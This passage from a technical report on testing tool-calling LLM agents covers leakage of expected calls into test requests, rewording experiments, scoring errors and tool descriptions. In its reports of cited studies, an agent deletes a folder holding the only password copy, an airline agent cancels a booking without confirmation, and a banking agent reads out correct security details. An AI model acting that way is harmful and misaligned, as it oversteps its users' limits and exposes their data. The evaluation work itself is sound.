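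The ranking makes the problem worse because a search for low scores will tend to favour requests that have lost information. A low score can mean that the intended action is hard to work out, or that the request no longer specifies it. For example, if the small model divides its probability evenly among the three comfortable classes, "business" contributes log ⅓, or about −1.10, to the score, compared with −0.05 at a probability of 0.95.

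Other strategies in the paper carry the same risk. One describes a task as "important" and "urgent" without giving its priority level. Another suggests that a bank account might be an old one, and a careful agent would check with the user before moving money from it. A user who hesitates can still be clear by settling on an answer, as in "high priority, no, make it medium", but "high priority, or maybe medium" leaves the priority undecided. Feng and colleagues don't report how many requests are ambiguous, so the 63.5% for valid classes may include some cases in which the agent was right to ask.

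Optional parameters need separate treatment. The prompt that Feng and colleagues used to create classes for the benchmark comparison leaves out the underspecified category for these parameters. That works if, for example, the user never mentions a travel class. But if the user asks for somewhere to stretch out and the agent leaves the travel class blank, the call ignores part of the request even though it is valid.

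One solution is to keep the vague rewording and change the expected response. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), which tests agents that remember earlier conversations, sorts mutations of a query into those that preserve its meaning, those that change its target, and those that make it unsupported. A tester could likewise move the vague travel request into the underspecified category and expect the agent to ask a question.

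The wording alone may not settle which category a request belongs to, so the tester also has to check the data in the test environment. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to return "the shirt I bought last week". The request looks complete until the agent checks the order history and finds several shirts. Similarly, a request to let Tom in looks clear until the agent finds two people called Tom on the lock's guest list.

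*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes TIPER, a newer system that guards against this drift during its search. TIPER searches for user behaviors that give the agent trouble, rather than for individual wordings. A *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user over several turns, follows a description of how to behave. After each round, another model studies the agent's failures and revises the description. TIPER keeps a revision only if the agent does worse and few of the failures come from the simulated user departing from the task. It then tests the best description on tasks it didn't use in the search.

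TIPER's results are also the closest thing to a test of TAI3's idea on newer agents. TIPER tested seven agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, in four domains. Average scores fell in all 28 combinations of agent and domain, by a median of 22.9 points. In telecom support, for example, GPT-5.4's score dropped from 81.5% to 56.2%. The size of the drop varied, and on maths problems GPT-5.4 lost 33.7 points while GLM-5.2 lost only 0.8. These figures measure how far task scores fall when users are awkward, so they aren't comparable with TAI3's percentages, but they show that newer agents are still sensitive to how users behave.

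Xie and colleagues also measured how often a simulated user spoils the test. They audited 872 conversations from τ-Trait, a benchmark from *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues) that gives simulated users traits such as impatience or incoherence. In 28.0% of the conversations, the simulated user made a mistake critical to the task. Among failed conversations in the experiment, the rate was at most 2.5% under TIPER and up to 21.4% under the other methods. A search for failures can evidently produce mostly sound tests, but only if it includes a way to rule out unsound ones.

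### Tests from written procedures

Customer-support teams often have a written procedure for each common problem, specifying what the agent should do at every step. A test based on a procedure can therefore include several turns of conversation and still have a known correct response at each turn. Arcadinho, Aparício and Almeida (2024), in *Automated test generation to evaluate tool-augmented LLMs as conversational AI agents*, used this idea to build ALMITA, a set of 1,420 tests.

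In one example procedure, a customer whose order hasn't arrived can cancel it or get a refund after giving a correct order number. GPT-4 turns the procedure into a graph of the agent's steps, then into a second graph of both sides of the conversation. The graph branches on whether the system finds the order number. At random points, the program adds customer messages that stray from the procedure or try to attack the agent. It then samples routes through the graph, favoring steps it has rarely visited, and GPT-4 writes a conversation for each route. The program cuts each conversation after every customer message or API reply and uses the agent's next message or API call as the expected response.

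The graphs seem to help, though the evidence is weak. Two annotators judged 192 of the 217 conversations generated with the graphs (88%) to be valid, compared with 34 of the 50 (68%) that GPT-4 wrote directly from the procedure. But people had removed faulty graphs before the first group was generated. Arcadinho and colleagues estimate that 78% of that group would have been valid without some of this filtering, and with only 50 conversations in the other group, the remaining ten-point difference could be due to chance. The filtering also reduced variety, from 84 customer problems at the start to 14 in the finished tests.

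GPT-4o, the best of the now outdated models tested, passed 88.9% of the individual tests but got every step right in only 14.1% of conversations. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a failure rate of 11.1% over 1,420 tests gives about 158 failures, and the 165 failed conversations must each contain at least one. Still, a model can pass most individual tests and fail most conversations, because a conversation has about seven tests on average and a single error is enough to fail it. The team also made a larger set with no human filtering, and the models ranked in the same order on it. Imperfect tests may therefore be good enough for comparing agents, even if the scores are off.

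### Tests from an agent's own behaviour

An outside tester may be able only to talk to the agent, with no access to the procedure. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentEval, a system that reconstructs the procedure from conversations. AgentEval holds 12 conversations with the agent, or 16 with a more complex agent, and labels each reply with the activity it represents. "What is your reservation code?" and "Please provide the confirmation number" get the same label. The labels become the nodes of a *workflow graph*, and an arrow connects two activities when one directly followed the other.

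For each node, a model writes tests in which the conversation reaches that point and then takes an unexpected turn. These tests target *boundaries*, points where the agent has to check something before it continues. In one test, the user asks for the details of "my reservation" before either side has identified the reservation. The agent passes if it first asks which one the user means or offers to look up the reservations.

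The team tried AgentEval on four agents from the customer-service benchmark τ³-bench, which handle airline bookings, retail orders, telecom support and banking. With at most 50 boundary tests per agent, it covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 different boundaries over five runs, depending on the agent. Tests that a model wrote from the same conversations without a graph covered fewer. The gap ranged from 0.6 boundaries in telecom, which is well within the variation between runs, to 9.6 in the airline domain.

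Some of the errors were serious. A customer asked to cancel an $8,872 booking and withdrew the request in the next message, but the airline agent had already cancelled it without asking for confirmation. The banking agent, given the wrong security details for a new card, read out the correct ones. An LLM auditor with access to the agents' source code reported faults in 81 runs of the boundary tests, but the team confirmed only 43 of them.

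AgentEval can also build the agent's mistakes into its tests. If the agent quotes a wrong price during the first conversations, that price becomes the expected answer in a test based on that reply. The method is therefore better suited to checking whether an update has changed an agent's behaviour than whether the agent understood its users.

The group's next system, *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to extract explicit rules from the agent's replies. Each rule pairs a condition with the behaviour it calls for. For example, the banking agent may change an account only after the user has correctly given two of four personal details. AdaT² combines a rule with one of 91 instructions for changing a test, such as "omit one required input". A user who wants a higher cash-withdrawal limit might then give only a date of birth. The expected response changes along with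 the request, so the agent passes if it asks for a second detail. TAI3, by contrast, keeps the expected response fixed when the wording changes, so a vague rewording can make its tests wrong.

In one domain, 126 statements and 91 instructions made 11,466 possible pairs, and AdaT² had at most 400 attempts. It favours statements unlike those it has already used. To choose an instruction, it uses a method for the *multi-armed bandit problem*, which takes its name from a gambler deciding between slot machines with unknown payouts. The score of instruction *k* is

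*f*(*k*) = *q*(*θ*ₖ) × *q*(*μ*ₖ) × *γ*ᵐ.

Here *q*(*θ*ₖ) is an optimistic estimate of how often the instruction can apply to a statement, and *q*(*μ*ₖ) is an optimistic estimate of the average reward from the resulting tests. The exponent *m* is the number of earlier attempts with that instruction. Since *γ* is 0.5, each attempt halves the score, which encourages variety.

The reward is highest when the agent passes the test and zero when it fails, whereas TAI3 searches for failures. The reasoning is that a mostly reliable agent should pass most sound tests, so a failure may well come from a faulty test. But the search can also steer away from instructions that expose real errors. Even so, 10 of the 12 runs in which a human expert confirmed a fault in the original agents came from tests written with an instruction.

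Across the four domains, between 62.7% and 83.3% of AdaT²'s tests were valid and had an expected response defined by the agent's own instructions, tools or knowledge base. For AgentEval the range was 47.7% to 68.1%, because many of its tests checked for general good manners that no rule required, such as asking for a missing value. Such a test isn't necessarily bad, since asking is often the right response even without a written rule. Lin and colleagues also planted eight policy errors in each of two agents. AdaT² detected all eight in the airline agent and four in the retail agent, while AgentEval detected five and two. AdaT² had more than three times as many tests, which probably explains part of its lead.

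The two systems tested both sides of fewer than a quarter of the boundaries they reached, and only one side of the rest. If a test checks only that the agent won't raise the withdrawal limit when a user gives only one personal detail, an agent that never raises the limit will pass. The tester also needs a request with two correct details, just as a printer ticket with no deadline needs to be paired with a complete one.

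## When the wording gives away the expected call

The systems in the previous section search for requests that agents misread. A request can also be too easy, when it contains so much of the expected call that the agent only has to copy it. This leakage happens because the generator starts with the completed call and has to write a request that leads back to it, whereas a user starts with a problem, such as a printer that won't print, and may never have seen the ticketing system's fields.

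Often nothing discourages the generator from copying. Bandlamudi and colleagues asked Mixtral what the natural-language utterance should be and gave it the function definition and the input parameters, but no description of the user or of what the user would know. A model given `priority=3` in such a prompt may write "priority 3".

Checking for faithfulness can make the problem worse. The IBM team's judge lowered the accuracy rating for missing, additional or incorrect values. A generator that copies every field avoids these penalties, but one that translates values into ordinary words, such as 3 into "high", may make mistakes. A tester who filters only for accuracy will therefore tend to keep requests that list the fields.

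### Five kinds of leakage

The wording of the printer ticket request can give away the expected call in five ways. For the example about the order of steps, suppose the ticket also needs the printer's asset number, which the agent has to look up with another tool.

| What leaks | Wording that leaks it | Wording that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | "Create a ticket" | "Can you get someone to fix the printer?" |
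| Parameter names | "with subject 'Printer offline' and due_by 2026-12-11" | "The printer's offline. I need it by Friday." |
| Values in the schema's format | "priority 3", "2026-12-11" | "high-priority", "by Friday" |
| Order of steps | "Look up the asset number of the second-floor printer, then put it in a new ticket" | "The second-floor printer's offline" |
| A fault in the request | "by Friday 4 December, if that date is still possible" | "by Friday 4 December" |

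How much a leak matters depends on the agent's other options. If its only tool is `create_ticket`, the words "create a ticket" give away very little. If it also has tools for updating, closing and listing tickets, it can pick the right one from the word "create" alone. Leaked parameter names matter most when two fields could take the same value. For example, if a ticket has both a due date and a follow-up date, the agent can tell from "due_by" which one the user means.

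Requests that an agent should reject or ask about can contain hints about the fault. If the generator has the information that a deadline has passed, it may add a phrase such as "if that date is still possible". The agent can then respond to the phrase without comparing the deadline with today's date. Likewise, "I haven't decided on a deadline yet" strongly suggests that the agent should ask for one. Real users who leave out a deadline usually don't know that the software needs it, so they have no reason to mention it.

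### Measuring the overlap

A simple way to look for leakage is to count how many words of the expected call also appear in the utterance. The expected call for the printer ticket has ten words if we split names at underscores and count the date as one word.

| Part of the expected call | Words | In the list of parameters | In the colleague's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and parameter names | create, ticket, subject, priority, due, by | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
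| Values | Printer, offline, 3, 2026-12-11 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Total | | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The list overlaps completely, as expected. The colleague's 50% overlap gives away little, though it looks high. Any office worker might say "ticket" and "priority", the user has to say what is wrong with the printer, and "by" matches only because the field is called `due_by`. More importantly, the request contains neither the 3 nor the formatted date, so checking each field makes more sense than relying on the total.

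The count can also miss leakage. If the colleague wrote "by 11 December 2026" instead of "by Friday", the score would still be 5 out of 10, although the agent would no longer have to work out which Friday the user meant. Splitting the date into year, month and day would catch some of this, but it would also produce more chance matches. A count of shared words also doesn't detect wording that reveals the order of steps or hints that the request is faulty.

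Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *RGFC*, developed more careful measures of this kind, though their goal was to catch agents that invent values. The first measure checks whether the user's request supports each value in the agent's call. Text must appear in the request, ignoring capitalization, a number must match a number there, and every item in a list must be supported. A second measure gives partial credit to text that shares only some words with the request.

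A tester can run the same calculation on the expected call before any agent sees the request, and treat a close match as a sign that the wording gives away the call. All three values match exactly in the version that lists the parameters, but none do in the colleague's version, where even "printer's offline" differs slightly from "Printer offline". An agent that correctly turned "high" into 3 might therefore seem to have made the value up. Garimella and colleagues acknowledge that their measures compare words, not meanings.

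Their results weakly suggest that good test requests do look like this. On examples from the Berkeley leaderboard, six small models averaged 0.605 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 for agreement with the reference calls, but only 42.9% of their calls passed all the checks for tool name, fields and supported values. The two figures measure different things, so the gap proves little, but one would expect it if some correct values don't appear in the request, like the 0.6 that the die-rolling player expressed as 60%.

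An exact match is sometimes fine, as with the email address mentioned earlier. As a rule, the request should include values that only the user knows and omit values that exist only in the software, such as the code for high priority, so that the agent has to find them.

### Does fluent wording cause more errors?

If agents benefit from leakage, they should do worse on requests that sound natural. To check this, Bandlamudi and colleagues grouped utterances by the judge's fluency rating, from 1 to 5. They kept only utterances with an accuracy rating of at least 4, so that garbled requests wouldn't distort the comparison. An agent can make several kinds of error in one case, so the same case can appear in more than one column.

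| Fluency | No errors | Wrong value | Wrong type | Missing parameter | Wrong tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 18% | 19% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | 68% | 29% | 32% | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 65% | 31% | 32% | 7% | 1% |

The share of cases without errors falls from 92% to 65%, and most of the drop comes before fluency 4. Agents almost always find the right tool but have difficulty filling in the fields, where a list of parameters helps most.

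Chance is unlikely to explain the 27-point difference. The results don't include the number of cases at each level, but we can infer a minimum from the percentages. Fluency 2 and fluency 5 both have shares that round to 1%, which requires at least 67 cases, because one in 66 would round to 2%. With 67 cases at each level, the 27-point difference would be about four standard errors. The three-point difference between fluency 4 and 5 could easily be noise.

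It's less clear that fluency causes the errors. The team didn't write a stiff and a fluent version of the same case, so the levels may differ in their APIs and number of parameters. A case with three values is easier to phrase naturally than one with twenty, and also easier for the agent, which would make fluent requests look easier than they are. But the fluent requests came disproportionately from the small fine-tuned generator, which was the less accurate of the two, and its errors could make fluent requests look harder than they are.

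The column for wrong types gives reason to doubt that wording is the main cause of the increase in errors. If it were, wrong types should rise much less than wrong values, but they rise by about the same amount. The schema specifies whether a field takes the number 100 or the text "100", and the wording of a request seldom affects this, though a stiff utterance may occasionally reveal the type, for example by copying the brackets around a list. Perhaps the fluent requests happened to involve APIs with awkward types.

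Some fluent utterances probably also omit details. An utterance can be rated 4 out of 5 for accuracy and still omit a value, and missing parameters rise from 1% to between 7% and 10%. But these omissions can explain only part of the drop. Even if the generator had left out every parameter missing at fluency 5, and those cases had no other errors, the share without errors would rise only from 65% to 72%.

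Strict scoring could account for more. In one of the team's examples of a wrong value, the agent gave "priority" where the expected call had "Priority". The agent would see the capital letter in an utterance that lists the parameters, but not in one that asks to "sort by priority". If the software accepts both, the agent understood the request and was marked wrong only for capitalization.

The figures also conflict with others in the same paper. When the team ran two agents on 629 cases with high accuracy ratings, Mistral-Large completed 53% without errors and Llama-3.1-405B completed 35%. In the table, the rate is at least 65% at every fluency level, so no mixture of levels can average 53% or 35%. The two sets of results must differ in some way the paper doesn't explain, such as the agent, cases or tool descriptions used.

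Tool descriptions are a plausible candidate because they had a very large effect. In a separate experiment on the 134 FreshService cases, the team added an example input to each tool description, and the share that Mistral-Large completed without errors rose from 11% to 76%. That is within the range of the fluency table. The examples may also leak parts of the expected calls, since the team produced them with the same method as the test cases. If the same model fills in both, some of an example's values may appear in the expected call.

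Natural wording therefore probably makes the agent's task harder, but the 27 points are a poor estimate of how much. A better experiment would use the same structured test cases for both styles and have people confirm that both versions contain every value.

### Taking the hints out

The simplest remedy is to forbid certain words. MCP-Flow, as described earlier, discards requests that resemble the tool description too closely. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) went further in *MCP-Atlas* and had experts write 1,000 requests that name no server, tool or parameter. They told the experts to use conversational phrasing that doesn't reveal the intended solution, and a second reviewer checked each request for leaked names. Each agent sees 6 to 37 tools and needs 2 to 8 of them.

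Preparing each task this carefully took an average of 4.6 hours of expert work, including checking and documentation, or about 4,600 hours in all. A generator can write a thousand requests in minutes, and a program can search them for tool names with almost no effort. But that search will miss a request that describes a tool without naming it, such as "use the thing that looks up asset numbers".

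Strong agents rarely fail by choosing the wrong tool, even when the request doesn't name one. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 20.9% of the tasks in May 2026, and choosing the wrong tool was the main cause of only 1.7% of those failures, or about four tasks in a thousand. Not using any tool caused 9.1% of them, or about 19 tasks in a thousand. The older reasoning model o3 Pro called no tool in 40.1% of the tasks it failed. Bandi and colleagues didn't run the same tasks with the tool names left in, so it isn't certain that naming a tool would have helped. But when a request names a tool, the agent doesn't have to decide whether it needs one, which is the first of the three decisions described at the start of this report.

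A model can also rewrite a request to remove wording that gives away the expected call. In *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), o4-mini found chains of tools in which one tool's output serves as another's input. It wrote a detailed task for each chain, then rewrote the task as a vague goal without tool names or steps. If a task needs exact inputs, as in unit conversion, the rewrite keeps all the numbers. The agent receives only the vague version, and its tools include those of ten irrelevant servers. The LLM judge that scores the result receives both versions.

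The rewritten requests are much more natural than a list of parameters, but traces of the original remain. In one published example, a user planning a camping trip from Denver asks for hotels within a radius of 20 km. Many people there would think in miles, so the figure looks like a parameter value left over from the original. Another example, about drug resistance in melanoma, lists six questions that correspond fairly closely to the available tools for genes, articles and clinical trials, so an agent could more or less follow the list in order.

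Both examples also end by insisting on real data and concrete evidence. Some users do write this way, but the rewriting has removed the tools' names only to add a hint that the agent should use tools rather than answer from memory. Failing to use tools was a real weakness in the results of Bandi and colleagues. It is hard to say how much difference any of this makes, because the main results of Wang and colleagues cover only the vague versions.

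Another approach is to leave details out of the request and put them where the agent can find them. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in which requests may be vague as long as the surrounding data show what the user wants. In one task, the user asks the agent to update a page of job candidates from a set of résumés, with special treatment for anyone who applied for a position that is no longer open. The request doesn't specify a format for the entries or say where to find the list of open positions, so the agent has to copy the format from existing entries and find the list itself.

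The same method would work for the printer ticket. The user could say "The printer's offline, can you log it as high priority?", and a page of office rules could require a deadline four days away for high-priority faults. A ticket logged on Monday 7 December would then be due on 11 December. The agent could look up the missing deadline instead of asking for it, but it would have to realize that such a page might exist, which is part of the skill that Li and colleagues want to test.

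Setting up one Toolathlon task, including its data, took a graduate student four to six hours, and each round of checking took about five more. Even so, not every request is vague. Another example, about marking homework, tells the agent to download the Python files from email attachments, run each one in the terminal, and give 10 points to programs that work and 0 to those that don't. A teacher would need to explain the marking scheme, but the instructions to download and run the files reveal the order of steps.

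### When the hint is also information

Removing a hint is safe only if the agent can still work out what the user wants. If the agent has the schema and today's date, replacing "priority 3" with "high priority", or "2026-12-11" with "by Friday", doesn't change *I*(*x*), the set of acceptable calls. Deleting "high priority" adds calls with priorities 1 and 2 to that set, so the agent should ask which priority the user wants.

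Indirect hints can be too vague, like TAI3's travel requests. A generator might turn "high priority" into "The printer's offline and we have a board meeting on Friday". Most people would take this as urgent, but some might choose medium priority if the meeting is four days away.

Avoiding the tool's name can cause the same problem. "Can you get someone to fix the printer?" works well if the agent can only create tickets. If it can also message the technician directly, either action would fulfil the request, and a test that accepts only a ticket would wrongly fail an agent that sends a message. The word "ticket" gave away part of the expected call, but it also specified which action the user wanted. A tester who removes it should either accept both actions or take the messaging tool away.

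MCP-Bench's rule of keeping the numbers protects against some of these losses. It works because most numbers in scientific tasks, such as a temperature or a sample size, come from the user. The rule would suit the printer ticket less well, since it would keep the 3. Scoring adds another risk because the judge is given the detailed version and may penalize an agent for missing a detail that the vague version leaves out.

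Expert writers don't avoid the problem entirely. Bandi and colleagues score an answer by the factual claims it should contain, and admit that an agent can recover some of those claims only through one particular reading of an ambiguous request. They set the pass mark at 75% of the claims, which reduces the harm from an occasional claim that depends on an ambiguous request. A single tool call has no such margin, since one wrong field usually makes the whole call wrong.

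### Removing one passage at a time

A tester can measure how much a hint helps by running the same agent on two versions of a request that differ only in that hint. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to study coding agents that do more than the user asked. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy up a folder that contains some obvious rubbish and a file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest, but in one run Claude Code deleted everything.

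Each of the 76 scenarios has two versions with identical files and scoring, but only one includes a passage stating what the agent may touch. An agent can follow that passage without thinking about what the user would want, so it hints at the right behaviour much as "if that date is still possible" does for a past deadline. The table shows how often Claude Code overstepped with three different models.

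| Model | With the passage | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% | 17.1 points |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% | 17.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% | 11.9 points |

A tester who used only the version with the passage would have concluded that the agent with GLM-4.6 never oversteps. Pairing makes this comparison fairer than IBM's comparison of fluency levels, because an easy scenario is equally easy in both versions.

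The size of the effect is much less certain. With a different random seed, the MiniMax-M2.7 agent overstepped in five scenarios without the passage (6.6%) instead of 16 (21.1%). The effect also shrank when Qu and colleagues randomly varied five features of the scenarios, including prompt style and the number of distracting files. For GLM-4.6, it fell from 17.1 to 2.6 points. They describe the paired scenarios as hand-picked cases that are particularly sensitive to the passage, so the larger figure is closer to an upper limit than an average.

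The same design suits tool calls. A tester could take 100 tickets and write each request twice, once with "priority 3" and once with "high priority", keeping every other word the same. Suppose the agent passes 90 of the first set and 80 of the second, with 12 tickets passing only with the number and 2 only with the word. Only these 14 tickets are evidence of whether the hint matters, because the others had the same result both times. By an exact test, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 1.3% if the hint made no difference. A second set of pairs could then vary the date.

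The pairs have to stay valid after the passage is removed. If the passage contained the only indication of what the user wants, we should expect the agent to fail more often without it, and those failures don't show that the agent was relying on a hint. Deleting the only copy of a password file is a mistake under almost any reading of "tidy up", but other scenarios may be less clear.

### Models tested on their own requests

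A model may also have an advantage on requests that it wrote itself, even if they contain no obvious hints. When it generates a request, it picks a phrase to express each value, and when it is tested as the agent, it has to recover the value from that phrase. It is likely to make the same associations in both directions. A phrase written by another model or a person might be harder for it to interpret.

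In the worst case, two mistakes cancel out. Suppose a model assumes that priority 1 is always the most urgent and overlooks that the schema defines 3 as high. When it generates the request, it turns the 3 in the printer ticket into "low priority". When it acts as the agent, it turns "low priority" back into 3. The call matches the expected one, so the test passes even though the model misread the schema both times and the request means the opposite of the record. An agent that read the schema correctly would send 1 and fail.

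Published results offer only weak clues about how large this advantage is. In the IBM experiment, Mixtral made up the values and wrote some of the utterances, and Mistral-Large, from the same company, did better than Llama-3.1-405B. But Llama made more type errors and more value errors, so it may simply have been worse at following schemas. In MCP-Bench, OpenAI's o4-mini both wrote the tasks and judged the answers, and OpenAI models took the first three places. But GPT-5 and o3 were strong models anyway, and the third, gpt-oss-120b, was only 0.002 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Writing the answer key doesn't guarantee success either. In MCP-Flow's tests, GPT-4o matched its own key in fewer than 60% of cases.

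Testers can reduce the risk by generating requests with a model that isn't one of the agents being tested. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery*, had o1 draft the 170 questions for their main comparison of systems that answer questions about geographic research data. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the systems they compared, drafted only the additional question sets. On the main set, Opus 4.7 scored 56 out of 100 for correctness and GPT-5.5, from the same company as o1, scored 55. There is no sign that GPT-5.5 benefited from its connection to o1, but a difference in ability between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 might hide such an advantage.

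To measure the advantage directly, a tester needs at least two models and has to test both on both sets of requests. As an invented example, suppose they get these scores:

| Agent | Requests written by model A | Requests written by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 84% |
| Model B | 80% | 82% |

Model A scores 6 points higher on its own requests than on B's, and B scores 2 points higher on its own than on A's. The average own-style advantage is therefore (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 points. This calculation cancels out each agent's general ability, and also the general difficulty of each set, because easier requests from A would raise A's difference and lower B's by the same amount. It works best if both models write requests for the same structured test cases and someone first removes the requests that don't match their case. If mismatched requests are left in, errors that a model makes both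 when writing requests and when responding to them would count as part of its advantage.

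## Rewording experiments and errors in scoring

When a tester rewords a request and the agent's score falls, the new wording may have confused the agent, or the scoring rule may have failed to recognize correct calls. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) reworded 200 requests while keeping the expected calls the same, and attributed most of the resulting failures to the scoring rule.

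### Two hundred reworded requests

The requests came from one of the harder single-turn sets in the Berkeley leaderboard. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the new versions, which had to keep every value so that the expected call would still be right. For example, a property with an annual depreciation rate of 3% became an asset that loses 3 percent of its worth each year. One author read 50 rewordings and found no change in meaning. The true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, but that is less than the drop for any of the nine models.

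| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.945 | 0.770 | 19% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.945 | 0.785 | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.925 | 0.765 | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.925 | 0.765 | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.965 | 0.825 | 15% |
| o1-mini | 0.905 | 0.770 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.965 | 0.835 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.975 | 0.850 | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.915 | 0.845 | 8% |

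The paper gives Claude 3.5 Haiku's drop as 11%, but a fall from 0.925 to 0.765 is 17%. The error may be in the scores, since Haiku's are identical to GPT-4o-mini's. This includes the score from a further test, where Haiku's reported percentage doesn't match its score either. If someone copied GPT-4o-mini's scores into Haiku's row, 11% could be correct. Either way, the drops across the nine models range from 8% to 19%.

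One of the original requests asks about the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days. The expected call goes to a humidity forecast tool, and the scoring rule accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. The reworded request says "Miami,FL", so the agents send "Miami, FL", which is correct but fails because it isn't one of the accepted values.

The agents were right to copy the place name, just as they would be right to copy an email address. The list of accepted values suited the original request, and nobody extended it when the wording changed. The list is also too lenient because it accepts "FL" alone, so an agent could pass without saying which city in Florida the user meant.

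Between 70% and 90% of the errors were mismatched parameter values like this one, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor conclude that the scoring rule caused most of the failures. That is plausible but not proven, because a mismatched value can be wrong, and they don't report how many a person would have accepted. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, failed 7 of the original requests and 35 of the reworded ones. Suppose 28 of the 35 (80%) were mismatched values. If all 28 were acceptable, only 7 real failures would remain, and the rewording would not have increased real failures. If half were acceptable, there would be 21, three times as many as before.

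Another part of the experiment kept the original wording but gave the agents about three extra tools per case, each related to the right one. Scores fell by an average of 3.7 points, compared with 13.9 for the rewording. The list of accepted values still suited these requests, so a larger share of this drop is probably due to agent errors. One of the published errors is still debatable, because an agent asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League requested the whole league table, which contains the answer.

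In the more recent *ToolRobustBench* (2026), the average score similarly fell from 0.979 under normal conditions to 0.773 when the benchmark disturbed what the user was asking for. Someone would have to read the failed calls to tell how much of that drop comes from misunderstanding.

### One correct answer for every wording

A tester can avoid most of this problem by choosing tasks whose correct answer doesn't depend on how the user writes. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) does this with support tickets about computer networks. The agent reads a ticket, investigates a working emulation of the network with 22 tools, and submits a diagnosis. In 72 of the scenarios the network is healthy and the user is mistaken, so the correct diagnosis is always that nothing is wrong.

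The team wrote a standard ticket for each healthy network, then rewrote it by hand in five ways. In one scenario, users at one site report that their gateway (the device that connects them to other networks) drops out for a few seconds at random, although tests show it is stable. In the "naive" version, the user is sure a router port is failing and wants someone to restart it. In the "novice" version, the user apologizes for not knowing more and suggests no cause. The other three versions change one aspect of these two.

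The team tested Claude Code and SADE, which both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a simpler agent that used GPT-5. Each agent saw the standard tickets three times and the rewritten ones twice. In the table, identifiers are details the agent can look up, such as addresses and device names. False diagnoses are given as a share of the runs that ended with a diagnosis.

| Ticket | How the user writes | Identifiers per ticket | False diagnoses | Runs without a diagnosis |
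|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Technical, suspects a cause | 3.2 | 17% | 5% |
| Naive | Non-technical, urgent, sure of the cause | 2.1 | 16% | 9% |
| Naive, unsure | As naive, but no longer sure | 2.1 | 35% | 19% |
| Naive, no detail | As naive and unsure, without identifiers | 0.0 | 47% | 22% |
| Novice | Non-technical, apologetic, no cause | 1.9 | 31% | 11% |
| Novice, confident | As novice, but demanding | 1.9 | 28% | 13% |

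A confident tone makes little difference on its own. The two novice versions contain the same identifiers, and the three-point gap between them could easily be chance. But making the naive user unsure more than doubles the rate of false diagnoses. Tseng and colleagues explain that a vague complaint gives the agent no definite claim to check and find false, so it keeps looking until it finds something slightly unusual and blames that.

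Claude Code was the most sensitive to wording. On tickets without identifiers, it ran out of turns in 49% of runs and reported a non-existent fault in 74% of the rest. About 13% of these runs ended with the right answer, compared with about 82% on the standard tickets.

The Miami problem is less likely to affect this scoring because every diagnosis includes a yes-or-no field for whether there is a fault. On a healthy network, "no" is correct for all six tickets, so there is no list of accepted values to update. An LLM judge also rates the explanations, but the rate of false diagnoses doesn't depend on those ratings. An agent that always answered "no" would get all six tickets right, but it would fail the benchmark's other 128 scenarios, which contain real faults.

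But the rewritten tickets differ in more than wording, because the version without identifiers leaves out which site has the problem. A technician would probably ask, but the agent has to submit a diagnosis. The 47% therefore partly measures the effect of missing information.

### Changing only the tool description

A poor tool description can also make an agent fail, even when the request is well worded and the scoring rule is fair. Bandlamudi and colleagues showed how large this effect can be in their FreshService experiment, where they added an example input to each tool description and changed nothing else. The table shows how often each error occurred in the 134 cases.

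| Error | Without an example | With an example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type, such as text where the tool expects a list | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong value | 33% | 7% |
| Invented parameter | 21% | 1% |
| Missing parameter | 21% | 1% |
| Failure to process the tool's output | 15% | 10% |
| Repeated calls to the same tool | 11% | 2% |
| Wrong tool | 7% | 3% |
| No errors | 11% | 76% |

Once Mistral-Large had an example, the number of error-free cases rose from about 15 to about 102. Since it then handled most of the same requests, it had probably understood many of them the first time but lacked the information to write the call correctly. The most common error, a wrong type, has little to do with what the user said. The first result alone would have suggested that the model misunderstands nine requests out of ten.

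The agent's call depends on the tool description *d* as well as the utterance *x*, so a gap in *d* looks like a misreading of *x*. For most types of error, the IBM framework therefore recommends changing the tool's definition, such as by clarifying parameter descriptions or adding examples of valid values. A tester can also give the description and the request to a competent person. If that person can't write the expected call either, the agent isn't at fault.

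Some of the improvement may also be leakage, because the examples and the test cases came from the same method. An example can reveal the test's conventions as well as individual values, and those conventions may differ from the software's. If the generator writes every number as text, the agent can learn this from the example and match the expected call, whether or not the software requires text.

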